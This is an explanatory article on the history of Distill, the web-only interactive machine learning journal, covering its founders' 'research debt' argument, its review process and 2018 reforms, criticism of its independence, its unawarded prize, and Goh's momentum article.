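# Distill, the interactive machine learning journal, 2016 to 2021

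## Why explaining research earned little credit, and the case for a new journal

Distill was a peer-reviewed, web-only journal of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its first articles appeared in 2016, it formally launched in March 2017, and the editors stopped taking submissions in July 2021. Many of its articles had interactive diagrams, which the browser recomputed immediately when a reader dragged a slider or changed an input.

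Distill's founders, Chris Olah and Shan Carter, worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. They thought that researchers who explained ideas well got too little credit for it, and that the PDF, the standard format for papers, did not allow the diagrams they most wanted to publish. In *Distill*, the post announcing the journal on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) wrote that such work did not count as a "real" academic contribution because no existing venue would take it.

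### How a paper earned credit

Most scientists publish in journals, but computer scientists publish mostly at conferences. An author submits a short paper by a fixed date, a committee finds reviewers for it, and if it is accepted, the author presents it at the meeting. Sutton and Gong (2017) put the usual acceptance rate at 10 to 30 percent. David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman defended publishing at conferences in *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a 1999 memo from the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories. They wrote that a conference paper reached print in about seven months, compared with one to two years for a journal article, and got more reviews. They conceded that conferences imposed page limits and left "little time to polish the paper".

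NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the field's top conferences, received 2,425 submissions in 2016 and accepted 568 of them, or 23 percent, according to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017). Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, potential impact, and "clarity and presentation", so clarity did count for something. The organizers had meant scores of 3 or higher for the top 30 percent of papers, but about 65 percent of the clarity scores reached that level, compared with 55 percent of the scores for technical quality. The papers may have been clearer than they were sound, or reviewers may have set a lower bar for clarity. Either way, the clarity score was for the presentation of a new result. A paper that only explained somebody else's result, however well, would probably have scored poorly on novelty.

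By then conferences were no longer the fastest way to share a result, because researchers could post papers on arXiv, a free server that puts them online without peer review. Sutton and Gong checked arXiv for the papers of 63 selective computer science conferences and found 65 percent of those from the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning. Authors had posted 48 percent before the conference announced its decisions (such early versions are called preprints). Researchers still relied on conferences for formal approval of their work, and organized that work around getting it. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, written some time after Distill's launch, Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher who sat on the NeurIPS advisory board, wrote that a deadline came round roughly every two months and that students would ask him for ideas they could finish in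 that time. He thought the system rewarded half-finished work. His impression, which was not based on a count, was that a new PhD had at least 50 percent more papers than one of 20 or 30 years earlier.

Hiring and promotion committees looked for a "contribution", and the 1999 memo takes its demanding definition of one from the computer scientist Fred Brooks. He observed that anyone can create something new in a field that builds its own objects of study, so a researcher has to show that the new thing is *better*, for example because it is faster or can solve a larger class of problems. It's hard to see how an explanation of existing research could meet that standard. Patterson, Snyder and Ullman did want committees to credit software and other working artifacts, partly because a running program shows things that can't fit on paper, an argument quite close to the one Distill later made for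 interactive diagrams. But they also warned that downloads and web hits measure popularity, which is not the same as impact, so a huge readership did not by itself show that a blog post had impact.

Sixteen years later, the same association returned to the problem in *Incentivizing Quality and Impact*. After interviews with more than 75 heads of academic and industrial computing units, Friedman and Schneider (2015) wrote that papers which synthesize or reframe existing research can be very valuable, but are "often not favored or popular" where prestigious venues want short submissions. They advised committees to judge job candidates on their best one or two publications, and candidates for tenure (a permanent post) on their best three to five, artifacts included. In the association's most recent guidance, *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, Amato, Daescu and colleagues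 (2025) report that the volume of papers has still grown, and that evaluators who cannot read them all count them instead. They also list wide use of someone's teaching materials as evidence of good teaching, under a separate heading from research.

### Articles that readers could change

Meanwhile, a few people had been showing what a web page could do that a PDF couldn't. Victor (2011), in *Explorable Explanations*, proposed texts whose claims readers can test by changing the inputs. One example analyzes a California ballot proposal to add $18 to the annual vehicle registration bill and spend the money on state parks. Readers can drag the $18 up or down, and the next paragraph updates the parks' budget and the number of visits. Another example is a textbook-style passage on a digital audio filter. By changing the filter's two settings, readers can discover that it becomes unstable at some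 settings and that the formula for the cutoff frequency, given without qualification, is only an approximation.

Victor wanted authors to publish arguments together with their working models, so that a skeptical reader could rebut an argument by editing the model. In a 2024 postscript he recommends Distill, but complains that almost all the articles now known as "explorable explanations" just teach. Distill was closer to those teaching articles than to what he had wanted.

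Mike Bostock's "Visualizing Algorithms" was another model. Bostock had created D3.js, a popular software library for drawing data in a browser, and worked as a graphics editor at The New York Times; Andrew (2014) reported the essay for Harvard's Nieman Lab on the day it appeared, 26 June 2014. One of its examples is a shortcut for shuffling a list: sort it, but let every comparison between two items come out at random. After a single run the list looks shuffled. Bostock ran the shortcut thousands of times and drew a grid with each item's starting position along one side and its final position along the other, colored by how often each combination came up. In the Firefox browser a strong diagonal stripe appeared, because many items had hardly moved. The picture exposed an error that a glance at the output would have missed. (The essay isn't strictly interactive, as Mill, in *Mike Bostock's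 algorithms*, points out, though it is very close in style to articles that are.)

Distill's most direct predecessor was Olah's blog. Among its posts, "Understanding LSTM Networks" explains a neural network design for handling sequences such as text, and "Visualizing MNIST" shows ways to represent images of handwritten digits as points on a plot.

Olah studied neural networks, and most of what Distill published is about them. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through many small calculations. Each calculation is done by a unit called a *neuron*, which multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the total (for instance, turn anything negative into zero). The result is the neuron's *activation* for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers,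 and each layer works on the activations of the layer before. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time, over many examples, until the outputs are mostly right. The finished network may contain millions of weights, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading through them. *Interpretability* is the study of what a trained network computes internally.

### Research debt

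On 22 March 2017, Distill published the case for its own creation in *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017). *Research Debt* compares a field of research to a mountain. Each generation piles new stones on top, so newcomers have further to climb before they can add their own. Olah and Carter consider much of this climb avoidable, though researchers tend to regard it as a rite of passage. They call the avoidable part debt, by analogy with technical debt, the programmers' term for software shortcuts that save time now but create more work later.

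They distinguish four forms, in a list that Raemon, in *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, reproduces in full:

- Poor exposition. No good explanation of an important idea exists, and everybody who needs the idea has to struggle for it.
- Undigested ideas. The idea itself is still rough, because nobody has yet found the right analogy or the right way to think about it.
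- Bad abstractions and notation. A field gets stuck with the first formalism that somebody came up with. Their example from physics is that an object with *extra* electrons has a negative charge.
- Noise. Too many papers compete for attention, and a reader has to fight with each one to get a one-sentence summary out of it. Olah and Carter think that experts feel the debt mainly in this form, and they put some of the blame on a system that rewards people for being prolific.

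Better prose would fix poor exposition, but it wouldn't do much about bad notation. This is why "Research Debt" describes the opposite of debt, *research distillation*, as research in its own right. (The term is unrelated to the training method called "distillation", in which a small model learns from a large one.) According to the essay, reworking an idea until it is clear can take as much effort and understanding as having it in the first place. If so, researchers can't hand this work to people who don't know the field.

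The heart of the essay is a small cost model. Getting an idea from one head into another takes work, which Olah and Carter call *interpretive labor*, and the explainer and the audience can divide that work between them in different ways. Suppose one author explains an idea to *N* readers. The author spends *a* hours explaining, once. Each reader spends *b* hours understanding. The total is

*a* + *bN*

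and the two efforts trade off against each other: up to a point, a larger *a* buys a smaller *b*. (Olah and Carter write the formula in "big O" notation, a convention for throwing constants away. Since their argument is entirely about the constants, it is safer to read it as an ordinary sum.)

If an author spends an extra 100 hours (360,000 seconds) on an article that 10,000 people read, the readers together save as much time as the author spent if the article saves them an average of 36 seconds each. If it saves each of them five minutes, they save about 833 hours in total. Olah and Carter make a similar calculation for Olah's blog, where the average post had over 100,000 readers. Saving one second for each of 100,000 readers saves about 28 hours in total, which they round up to 30.

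But the author has still spent 100 hours. The time saved goes to strangers, who don't compensate the author and most of whom won't know about the extra work. Economists call this an externality, an effect on other people that the person making the decision has no reason to take into account. The essay describes this problem without using the term. To save the most time overall, the author should keep polishing until another hour of work would save readers less than an hour in total, or about a third of a second each for 10,000 readers. An author considering only their own interests would sensibly stop once the paper was good enough for reviewers to accept.

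Olah and Carter also apply the model to a group of researchers who all read each other's work, and find that the problem persists even though everyone in the group is also a reader. In an example with invented numbers, a researcher has 500 hours a year for writing up her own work and understanding other people's. If writing up takes 100 hours and understanding a colleague's work takes 4, she can keep up with 100 colleagues. If *everyone* spends 200 hours on writing up, and this halves the reading time to 2 hours, she can keep up with 150. But if she alone makes the change, her colleagues' papers still take 4 hours each, and she can keep up with only 75 colleagues in her remaining 300 hours. So neither she nor anyone else makes the change. When there is too much to read, people specialize, and the field splits into areas whose researchers no longer follow each other's work.

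Olah and Carter think plenty of people would love to do distillation, but that good researchers mostly avoid it because explaining takes time away from getting results. Those who want to specialize in it have no career path, nowhere to learn and few role models. In their view, the underlying problem is that the research community doesn't see distillation as a real contribution. They grant that some researchers want their work to look difficult, whether to hide a weak result or to hold off competitors, but doubt that this is the main reason so few do distillation.

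A journal for clear writing would get no submissions if researchers were obscure on purpose, but it might attract them if researchers are willing to write clearly and aren't rewarded for it.

### Whether a journal was the remedy

Olah and Carter give no data for these claims. Their view of other researchers' motives rests on their own experience, as they acknowledge: "Perhaps things are different in other fields, or I'm not cynical enough." People who love explaining things probably also seek out the author of a famous explanatory blog, which would make them seem more numerous than they are. The essay did resonate with readers. Lucy Keer had wanted to leave academia after her physics thesis, and her June 2017 response, drossbucket's *Research debt, double distilled*, reads like an example of what the essay describes. She wrote that people of this temperament "tend to disappear quickly" from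 a system that rewards only getting to the top first. Writers were still using the term eight years later, as in Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025). But none of this measures how large the debt is or how many would-be distillers there are.

Another weakness of the model is that its conclusion depends on *N*, the number of readers. Almost any amount of polishing is worthwhile for 10,000 readers, but with only ten, the extra 100 hours have to save each of them ten hours. The model therefore strongly supports explaining the few ideas that very many people need, but only weakly supports polishing every paper. Large readership counts are also a somewhat unreliable measure of time saved, since they can include visitors who open a post and leave after a paragraph.

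Explainers do get some reward. One commenter on Keer's post claimed that when several people discover the same thing, fame goes to whoever explains it best. Olah and Carter mention a "strange kind of informal support" that had helped Olah a great deal, but they object that nobody can plan a career around it.

Instead, they offered the journal, a $10,000 prize for outstanding work, and software for building interactive articles. In terms of the model, the software reduces the author's hours, while the journal and the prize give the author some reward for them. Distill's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, describes researchers who had made something for the web and then had to wrap it in a "proxy paper", a conventional publication written to get credit for the work. The journal suited these researchers exactly, because it reviewed the web article itself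 and so made the extra paper unnecessary.

Distill had much less to offer people who wanted a career in research distillation. A journal could give them examples to learn from and a publication to list on a CV, but not a salary or a place to train. Olah and Carter acknowledged this, calling their effort "just a start" and hoping that the jobs would come with time.

A Distill article on a CV helped a candidate only as much as the committee valued it. A committee that read a candidate's best three to five pieces of work, as Friedman and Schneider had asked, could give credit to a superb web article whether or not a journal had published it. One that judged work by its venue would need to have heard of Distill, which was brand new and was a journal in a field that prefers conferences. So the plan depended on committees that cared about formal venues but would trust an unfamiliar one. The founders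 presumably saw this difficulty, since they recruited a steering committee of leading figures in machine learning and interface design.

Keer's easier alternative was for anyone with decent notes on a badly explained topic to tidy them up and put them online, which would reduce the research debt a little. This brings no formal credit, but it is how Olah's blog had found its readers. By the time the editors stopped publishing in 2021, they no longer believed their theory that such work needed a journal's support.

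## The launch, the review process and the revision of 2018

Distill published articles for six months before it announced itself as a journal. In September 2016 Olah and Carter published an illustrated guide to attention, a technique that lets a neural network give more weight to the relevant part of its input. Three more articles appeared by December. One was about t-SNE, a method for plotting complicated data on a flat page. Another explained the checkerboard patterns that often appear in images made by neural networks, and the last let readers play with a network that imitates handwriting. The editors wanted the issue number to match the month, so Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* lists the September issue as volume 1, issue 9, although issues 1 to 8 never existed.

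Distill formally launched on 20 March 2017, when Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, a research group belonging to the startup investor Y Combinator, announced the journal on their websites. Google employed the two founding editors, Olah and Carter. For OpenAI, Brockman and Karpathy (2017) wrote that Andrej Karpathy would sit on the steering committee and that Greg Brockman was helping to pay for a prize. For DeepMind, Mohamed and King (2017) wrote that the company would also sponsor the prize and that Shakir Mohamed was joining the committee. Michael Nielsen of YC Research was another member, and Packt, a publisher of programming books, also listed Mike Bostock as a member. None of the four announcements mentions money for running the journal.

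Nielsen (2017) told Y Combinator's readers that Distill had an ISSN, the serial number that libraries use for periodicals, and that Google Scholar would list its articles, which would help authors get academic credit. He also wrote that Olah and Carter were committed to helping authors with their explanations and visuals, which later took them a great deal of time.

Olah explained his personal reasons for wanting a journal on his blog on the day of the launch (colah, 2017). He said that readers had opened his articles more than two million times and that some university courses used them, yet his work often felt illegitimate to him. He thrived on explaining other people's discoveries but found it hard not to see that as secondary to research. The idea of research debt was his answer to this insecurity. He found from talking to others that he wasn't the only one who felt it.

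Olah's other reasons were more practical. The owner of a personal blog gets most of the credit for what appears there, so a co-author gains little, and a company's blog excludes outside collaborators. A journal would avoid both problems. Olah also felt trapped by his own standards, since most of his posts had taken between 50 and 200 hours. He wanted to write about other things, such as animal welfare, without using the attention that machine learning researchers had given him.

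### One article's way through the journal

Authors began each Distill article by creating a repository for it on GitHub, a website where programmers store their code. A repository is a project's folder with a record of every change to it. Authors could copy Distill's example article from GitHub, rename it and start writing.

Each article was an ordinary web page, and the *Distill template*, the journal's open-source layout code, made it look like a scholarly publication. According to Distill's guide *How to Create a Distill Article*, an author loaded the template by adding one line to the page, then filled in a short block with the title, authors and affiliations. Authors supplied references in BibTeX, a format that many researchers already used for their PDFs. The template numbered the citations, displayed the full reference when a reader pointed at a number, and compiled the bibliography.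 It handled footnotes similarly, and offered several widths so that a large diagram could extend beyond the text column or fill the screen.

The template saved authors the typesetting, but it did not make the diagrams. The guide recommended drawing programs such as Adobe Illustrator for still pictures and D3.js, which required programming, for moving ones. Designing a diagram that explained something and getting it to respond to the reader was the slow and unusual part of the work, and it stayed about as hard as before.

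Distill's software automatically rebuilt each draft article and put it at a password-protected address, where authors could show it to colleagues. *Distill Update 2018*, the editors' public review of the journal's first year, dated 14 August 2018, describes this arrangement.

To submit, the author emailed the editors and gave the reviewers access to the repository. Distill's instructions for authors, *Publishing in the Distill Research Journal*, describe the next steps as they stood after 2018. An editor decided whether the submission looked like a fit, usually within one to four weeks. If it did, the editor chose outside reviewers, who took another one to three months. Reviewers posted their comments as GitHub issues, which are discussion threads attached to a repository, and the author replied there.

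The editors and reviewers judged three things:

- Advancing dialogue. The article had to move the research community's conversation forward significantly. A new result could do this, but so could a new perspective on a known result, or even commentary on public policy.
- Outstanding communication. This often meant interactive diagrams, though not always.
- Scientific integrity. Besides reporting results accurately, authors had to make sure that their summary of the work matched the results, and be open about its weaknesses.

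The journal had no word limit. It accepted original research and expositions of existing research on equal terms, along with occasional essays, datasets and tools.

*Why Momentum Really Works*, by Gabriel Goh, is a good example of the early, less formal process. The article uses diagrams that readers can adjust to analyze momentum, a standard way to speed up the training of neural networks. In his acknowledgments, Goh (2017) credits Carter with completely redesigning many of the interactive diagrams and giving all the figures a consistent look. Olah commented on everything from the structure of the argument to the alignment of the equations. Nielsen, from the steering committee, thought of the title. The two reviewers were Matt Hoffman, who signed his review, and an anonymous "Reviewer B", who found two non-trivial errors in the manuscript.

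When Distill published an article, its repository became public and moved to Distill's GitHub account, so anyone could read the reviews. If the editors rejected an article, its author decided whether to release the reviews. Outsiders can therefore see why Distill accepted an article, but usually not why it rejected one, and they can't tell how selective it was.

Each published article got a DOI, a permanent identifier that other papers can cite even if the web address changes (Goh's ends in 00006). Each also had a free license that let anyone reuse the text and diagrams with attribution.

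Review continued after publication, because readers could also open issues or submit a "pull request", a proposed edit that the repository's owner can accept. One of Goh's readers spotted an equation that was off by one, and another corrected typos and grammar throughout the article. If a reader raised a serious problem and the author didn't deal with it, Distill could display the complaint in the article's margin.

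Readers' corrections could be handled only while somebody maintained the repositories. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / distillpub/post--multimodal issues and pull requests* lists the corrections readers submitted to a 2021 article on neurons that respond to both pictures and words. Several were still open more than three years later. Most of these were about typos, but one reported that a figure's text and image didn't match. The journal had stopped operating by then, so the open corrections are weak evidence of how promptly the editors handled corrections in its active years.

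### Editors as mentors and judges

Carter's work on Goh's diagrams was an example of the journal's original policy. Few researchers had the design skills for a Distill article, so the editors offered authors extensive help with their submissions. The same editors then decided whether to publish the articles.

These two jobs conflict. Mentors want their authors to succeed, and after dozens of hours of work, they find it painful to reject an article. They may also keep asking for improvements because this postpones the decision. According to Distill's 2018 update, the dual role left some editors "paralyzed", or nearly so, and some authors got a slow and indecisive review as a result. In the statement announcing the journal's closure, Distill (2021) added that an editor's help could amount to an author's share of the work. Authors sometimes offered to make the editor a co-author. An editor who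 accepted could no longer judge the article independently, and one who refused got no credit for the work.

In 2018 the editors estimated that mentoring could take 20 to 80 hours per article. At that rate, the 12 papers Distill had published by then would have taken 240 to 960 hours, or six to 24 weeks of full-time work. The editors were unpaid and did this on top of their research jobs.

The true total could be higher or lower. Editors wrote or co-wrote eight of the 12 papers, which presumably needed less mentoring. The estimate for the other four alone is only 80 to 320 hours. But the editors also mentored people whose submissions hadn't been published, and the update doesn't include a count of them.

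The reasoning in *Research Debt* would justify even the highest figure, 960 hours of editing. The journal had over a million readers in this period, so the editing would have saved as much time as it took if it saved each of them three and a half seconds. But the first policy had shifted much of the unrewarded effort from the authors to the editors, who weren't rewarded for it either.

### What the first year's figures show

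The million readers had viewed Distill's articles more than 2.9 million times. Several articles linked to notebooks, web pages on which a reader can run and change the authors' code without installing anything. More than 6,000 people had opened one. That was only about 3 percent of those articles' readers, but it is a lot of people for the code behind a research paper.

The papers averaged 23 citations each, according to Google Scholar. The editors calculated that this would put Distill in the top 2 percent of the journals in *Journal Citation Reports*, a commercial database that ranks journals by how often other papers cite them. They called the comparison "somewhat unfair", because it is easier for a journal to publish mostly influential papers when it publishes very few.

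The comparison is even less reliable because Google Scholar counts citations from preprints and theses as well as journals, so its numbers tend to be higher than those of a database that covers only selected journals. With only 12 papers, one or two widely cited ones can also raise the average considerably. The figure does show that researchers cited these web pages as they would any other paper, about 276 times in total, but not whether a hiring committee would be impressed.

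The editors were less happy about having only 12 papers. After Goh's article in April 2017, a month after the launch, they published nothing until November. They considered lowering their standards but decided that Distill could stay a small "bespoke" journal for the foreseeable future. They thought its main service was to make unusual kinds of research respectable and show what was possible, which depended more on the quality of the articles than on their number.

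### Kent Anderson's criticism

In June 2018, two months before the update, Kent Anderson, a former publishing director of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had assessed Distill much more harshly. In "Has Google Become a Journal Publisher?", written for The Scholarly Kitchen, the academic publishing blog he had founded, he found it tempting to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal".

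Anderson counted 26 authors across the journal's ten articles, of whom 21 worked at Google and 12 were editors of the journal. He also doubted that Distill was independent. Carter and Olah had called it "an independent organization" in their launch post on Google's research blog, and its official publisher was the Distill Working Group. Anderson could find no tax registration or similar filing for either Distill or the group, and Google owned the journal's web domain. He had emailed the editors and a member of the steering committee about this, but nobody had replied.

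Anderson's figures are wrong as a count of people. Distill's own article list shows only 15 different authors for the ten articles published by June 2018. Anderson evidently added up the names on every article, so Olah, who co-wrote six of them, counted as six editors. Even by that method, the total is 28, not 26. The three editors are Olah, Carter and Arvind Satyanarayan.

| Ten articles to June 2018 | Total | Editors | Share |
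|---|---|---|---|
| Names on articles, repeats included | 28 | 12 | 43% |
| Different people | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Articles with at least one editor as author | 10 | 7 | 70% |

Anderson's count of 21 Google employees must also include repeats, since there were only 15 authors. If the five outsiders he counted were different people, at most ten authors worked at Google, or two thirds instead of his four fifths.

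Counting people makes the journal look more open than Anderson described it, but counting articles makes it look less open. The second measure is arguably the fairest, because a journal accepts or rejects articles. Editors had helped to write seven of the ten articles. The other three, on t-SNE, momentum and a technique for speech recognition, came entirely from other people.

Satyanarayan is a marginal case because, by Anderson's account, he became an editor two months after his article came out. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a post about the article on Google's blog (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018), lists him as a visiting researcher. Leaving him out doesn't change the count of seven, because Olah and Carter were among his co-authors.

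Anderson was probably right that no legally separate organization existed. Distill described the Working Group only as a group of machine learning researchers based mainly around San Francisco. His explanation is much weaker. He suggested that Google avoided claiming the journal because, if it admitted to being a publisher, it might lose the legal protections it had as a platform for other people's content. He offered no evidence that anyone at Google had considered this. The same facts would also fit two employees running a journal in their spare time and never doing the paperwork.

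One reader commented that IBM and Bell Labs had published house journals too. Anderson answered that those were labeled as company journals, and that he was objecting to the lack of transparency. That objection is stronger than his statistics. Distill printed its authors' affiliations at the top of every article, so readers could easily see who worked at Google, but the journal's own connection to the company was harder to discover.

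Anderson advised Distill to add an editorial board and a layer of management if it wanted to be a true academic journal. Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, replied on downes.ca that The Scholarly Kitchen was largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies. He thought people already took Distill seriously, and that the other journals needed to adapt instead. He may well have been right about its reputation, but that doesn't settle whether editors should publish in their own journal. The editors defended the practice only in 2021, when they were closing Distill down.

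Anderson did like the reviews on GitHub, which he called an intriguing way to conduct peer review. He also noticed that the editors had posted a draft review form online and invited comments, but had received very few after three weeks.

### The reforms of August 2018

The 2018 update doesn't mention Anderson, and the editors had clearly been working on at least one of its reforms, the review form, before he wrote. But they did address conflicts of interest, explaining that few people combined machine learning with this style of communication and that many of them knew each other.

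The editors stopped mentoring authors during review. Distill now considered only complete articles and judged them as they were, though the old policy still applied to anything already submitted. The editors hoped to find ways of helping authors that didn't take tens of hours for each one. In the meantime, authors had to do that work themselves. Distill warned them to expect to spend 100 hours or more on an article, and they needed at least one collaborator who was very enthusiastic about explaining things well. The change reduced the editors' work, but it made Distill less useful to the researchers it had set out to help, those who had a good idea for an explanation but no training in design.

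The review form became the Distill Reviewer Worksheet, on which reviewers give 11 scores from 1 to 5. One is for the significance of the contribution, and under the instructions, better explanations, conceptual progress and new interfaces all count as important research contributions. Five are for communication: the structure, the writing, the style of the diagrams, how much the diagrams or other aids to thinking contribute, and how readable the article is given the difficulty of its topic. The other five are for scientific integrity, including how easily somebody could replicate or falsify the results and whether a lay person could understand the article's limitations.

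Unlike the 2016 NIPS form, the worksheet has no score for novelty. It gave reviewers a definite way to reward a good explanation and authors a checklist to use before submitting. Much still depended on the reviewer's taste, particularly since the style guide for diagrams was "forthcoming". Six of the eight people thanked in the worksheet for their feedback had already published in Distill, which again shows how small the community was.

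When editors had a conflict of interest, an outside researcher, called the *acting editor*, now made the decision. Distill had used acting editors before, but its steering committee had found them, with Ian Goodfellow, a well-known deep learning researcher, doing much of the searching. Now the editors chose one themselves. An acting editor had to belong to the relevant research community and be at arm's length from the authors, and Distill made their name public if the article was published. An editor could no longer take any part in reviewing their own article, but their colleagues still chose the acting editor, so the separation was less complete than it would be at a journal with a large board. Publishing the name let readers check how close the acting editor was to the authors.

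The editors also spelled out a rule against dual submission. They could consider only articles that differed substantially from anything formally published elsewhere, and they were cautious about work that had appeared informally. Most journals have a similar rule, but Distill had an additional reason for it. If authors put the research in a PDF and a friendly version in Distill, committees would treat Distill as a place for "accompanying blog posts".

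That makes sense for the journal, but it made publishing there riskier for authors. They didn't have to write a proxy paper, but they also had none to fall back on if a committee had never heard of Distill. A young researcher with 100 hours to work on a paper would be risking all of them on the reputation of a journal with 12 papers. An established researcher could more easily take that risk, and an employee of an industrial laboratory might not care much about committees, which may partly explain why so many of the early authors worked at Google.

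The remaining plans were to recruit more editors. Satyanarayan, whose background was in data visualization and user interface design, joined as an editor. The editors also wanted to expand slowly into other sciences, within a single journal, if they could find the right editors. Each new field would need two editors, so that they could discuss difficult cases and the journal wouldn't depend on one person. As a test, a candidate could submit an article from the new field. The existing editors would judge the explanation, and an outside editor would judge the science.

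They also worried that standards as high as theirs might encourage authors to keep results to themselves until everything was polished, which could be bad for the field. They did not resolve this, but they hoped to publish more short articles on narrow topics and asked readers for ideas.

### The Distill Prize

The Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning was to give authors awards of $10,000 each. Its initial endowment of $125,000, enough for 12 awards, came from Olah, Brockman, DeepMind, the Google engineer Jeff Dean, and the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. Olah contributed $25,000.

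Distill's rules made the prize legally and financially separate from the journal. Work published anywhere could win, so the prize could go to bloggers and lecturers who would never write a Distill article. People could nominate others but not themselves. The first awards were due in 2018, for work completed before 1 January of that year, and the organizers aimed to decide by the end of February.

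Open Philanthropy contributed $25,000, agreed to administer the prize, and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. On its grant page, *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, it said it hoped the prize would encourage researchers to understand thoroughly how their systems work, and would introduce Open Philanthropy to people who could think and write clearly about those systems. It estimated that without its money there was a 60 percent chance that the prize would run just as well, a 30 percent chance that it would run less well, and a 10 percent chance that it wouldn't go ahead.

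The February date passed with no announcement. In the August update the editors reported 59 submissions, several of them lecture series with many hours of material. They hadn't expected submissions of that kind and had no good way to evaluate them, and they admitted they had been perfectionists about the rest. They now hoped to make the award by Thanksgiving, in late November 2018. Although the prize was supposed to be independent of the journal, the editors described the evaluation as their own work, so the same few overworked volunteers seem to have done much of the judging.

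There is no public record that anybody won the prize. Neither Distill's page about the prize nor Open Philanthropy's page about the grant names a winner, and the editors' closing statement of 2021 doesn't mention the prize. It is also unclear what became of the $125,000. Distill's front page still advertises "$10,000 Prizes", although it now describes the journal in the past tense.

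## What the interactive articles explained, and whether interaction helps readers

Two of Distill's early articles, Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* and the guide to reading t-SNE plots, explain methods that machine learning researchers already used every day, with diagrams that readers can change.

### Momentum

To picture how a neural network is trained, imagine a landscape in which each position is a choice of weights and the height is the size of the network's error. *Gradient descent* goes downhill in small steps:

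new *w* = *w* − *α* × (slope at *w*)

Here *w* is the current position and *α* is the step size. The gradient gives the slope in every direction. Gradient descent works badly in a long, narrow valley, where the steps bounce between the steep walls and make little progress along the gently sloping floor.

Momentum adds a short-term memory of earlier slopes, *z*:

new *z* = *β* × *z* + (slope at *w*)

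new *w* = *w* − *α* × (new *z*)

The setting *β*, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the memory the method keeps at each step. When *β* is 0, the method is ordinary gradient descent, and 0.99 is a common choice. The usual explanation compares gradient descent to a man walking down a hill and momentum to a heavy ball rolling down it. Goh accepts this explanation but thinks it leaves out too much, such as why momentum produces oscillations of its own.

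To get exact answers, he studies a *convex quadratic*, a landscape shaped like a bowl that may be stretched in some directions. Its formula is ½*w*ᵀ*Aw* − *b*ᵀ*w*, where the matrix *A* contains the curvature and *b* is a fixed list of numbers. Every such bowl has a set of perpendicular directions, the *eigenvectors* of *A*, along which the problem comes apart. In each of these directions the slope depends only on the distance *x* from the bottom of the bowl. It equals *λx*, where the *eigenvalue* *λ* measures how sharply the bowl curves that way. A step of gradient descent therefore subtracts *αλx* from *x*:

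new *x* = (1 − *αλ*) × *x*

A problem with a thousand weights becomes a thousand separate problems, each of which consists of repeatedly multiplying one number by a fixed factor.

In one of Goh's diagrams, the eigenvalues are 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With a step-size of 1, gradient descent removes all the error in the steepest direction in one step, but only 1 percent per step in the shallowest. A larger step-size would speed up progress in the shallowest direction, but the steepest direction limits how large it can be. Above 2, the factor for the steepest direction drops below −1, and the error there grows with every step.

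The *condition number*, *κ*, is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, which is 100 in this example. The best step-size makes the steepest and shallowest directions improve equally fast. Each step then multiplies the error by

(*κ* − 1) / (*κ* + 1)

With momentum, and the best choice of both *α* and *β*, the factor is

(√*κ* − 1) / (√*κ* + 1)

For *κ* = 100, these factors are about 0.98 and 0.82. The difference compounds with each step, so cutting the error to a thousandth takes about 345 steps at the first rate and 34 at the second. For *κ* = 10,000, it takes roughly 34,500 and 345 steps.

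The formulas describe only the long run, as Goh warns in the caption to a diagram with sliders for *α* and *β*. At the best settings for *κ* = 100, the error in the steepest direction first grows to about 3.7 times its starting size by the fourth step, and cutting it to a thousandth of that starting size actually takes 58 steps. That is still six times faster than gradient descent, but a reader who knew only the formula would not expect the error to grow at first. With the sliders, readers can watch the error rise and oscillate before it settles, and find out which settings make the oscillations larger.

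Another diagram shows a single direction as a weight on a spring. Its position is *x*, its velocity comes from the memory *z*, and *β* determines how much velocity it keeps at each step. The weight returns slowly to rest if *β* is too low, and overshoots and swings back and forth if *β* is too high. The best value is the boundary between the two, (1 − √(*αλ*))². For *α* = 1 and *λ* = 0.01, this is 0.81, and the error then shrinks by about 10 percent a step in the long run, compared with 1 percent without momentum.

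According to Distill's 2018 update, Goh found gaps in his own thinking when he had to turn his mental picture into diagrams a computer could draw. He also discovered that momentum "flattens" the spectrum of eigenvalues in surprising ways. This probably means that momentum evens out how fast errors shrink in different directions. In the example, gradient descent at its best step-size multiplies the errors in the three directions by about 0.98, 0.80 and 0.98 per step, ignoring signs. At momentum's best settings, all three errors shrink in the long run by the same factor of 0.82 per step, although the directions' curvatures differ a hundredfold. Once *β* is high enough for a direction to oscillate, its rate is √*β*, whatever its eigenvalue.

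One of the article's footnotes mistakenly gives this rate as 2√*β*. For *β* = 0.99, the rate would be 1.99, so the error would nearly double at every step. But the diagram at the top of the page has *β* set to 0.99, and its path moves toward the minimum. A reader can therefore check the formula against the working model, much as Victor had hoped in his essay on explorable explanations.

The separate directions also explain why early stopping works. When Goh fits a curve to noisy data points, the directions that gradient descent learns slowest are those most sensitive to noise. If the programmer stops training early, the curve fits the robust patterns but little of the noise.

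Goh ends his analysis by asking whether another method could beat momentum. He uses a chain of 25 numbers, all starting at zero, in which each number is tied to its neighbors and only the first is pulled toward 1. The slope at each position depends only on that number and its neighbors, so a change can travel just one place per step. After ten steps, the eleventh number is still zero. His diagram plots the first 50 steps, and a triangle of it stays blank wherever the reader sets the sliders. Goh uses this limit to prove that, on very long chains of this kind, no method in a broad class can beat momentum's long-run rate of convergence. The class includes Adam, one of the most popular methods for training neural networks.

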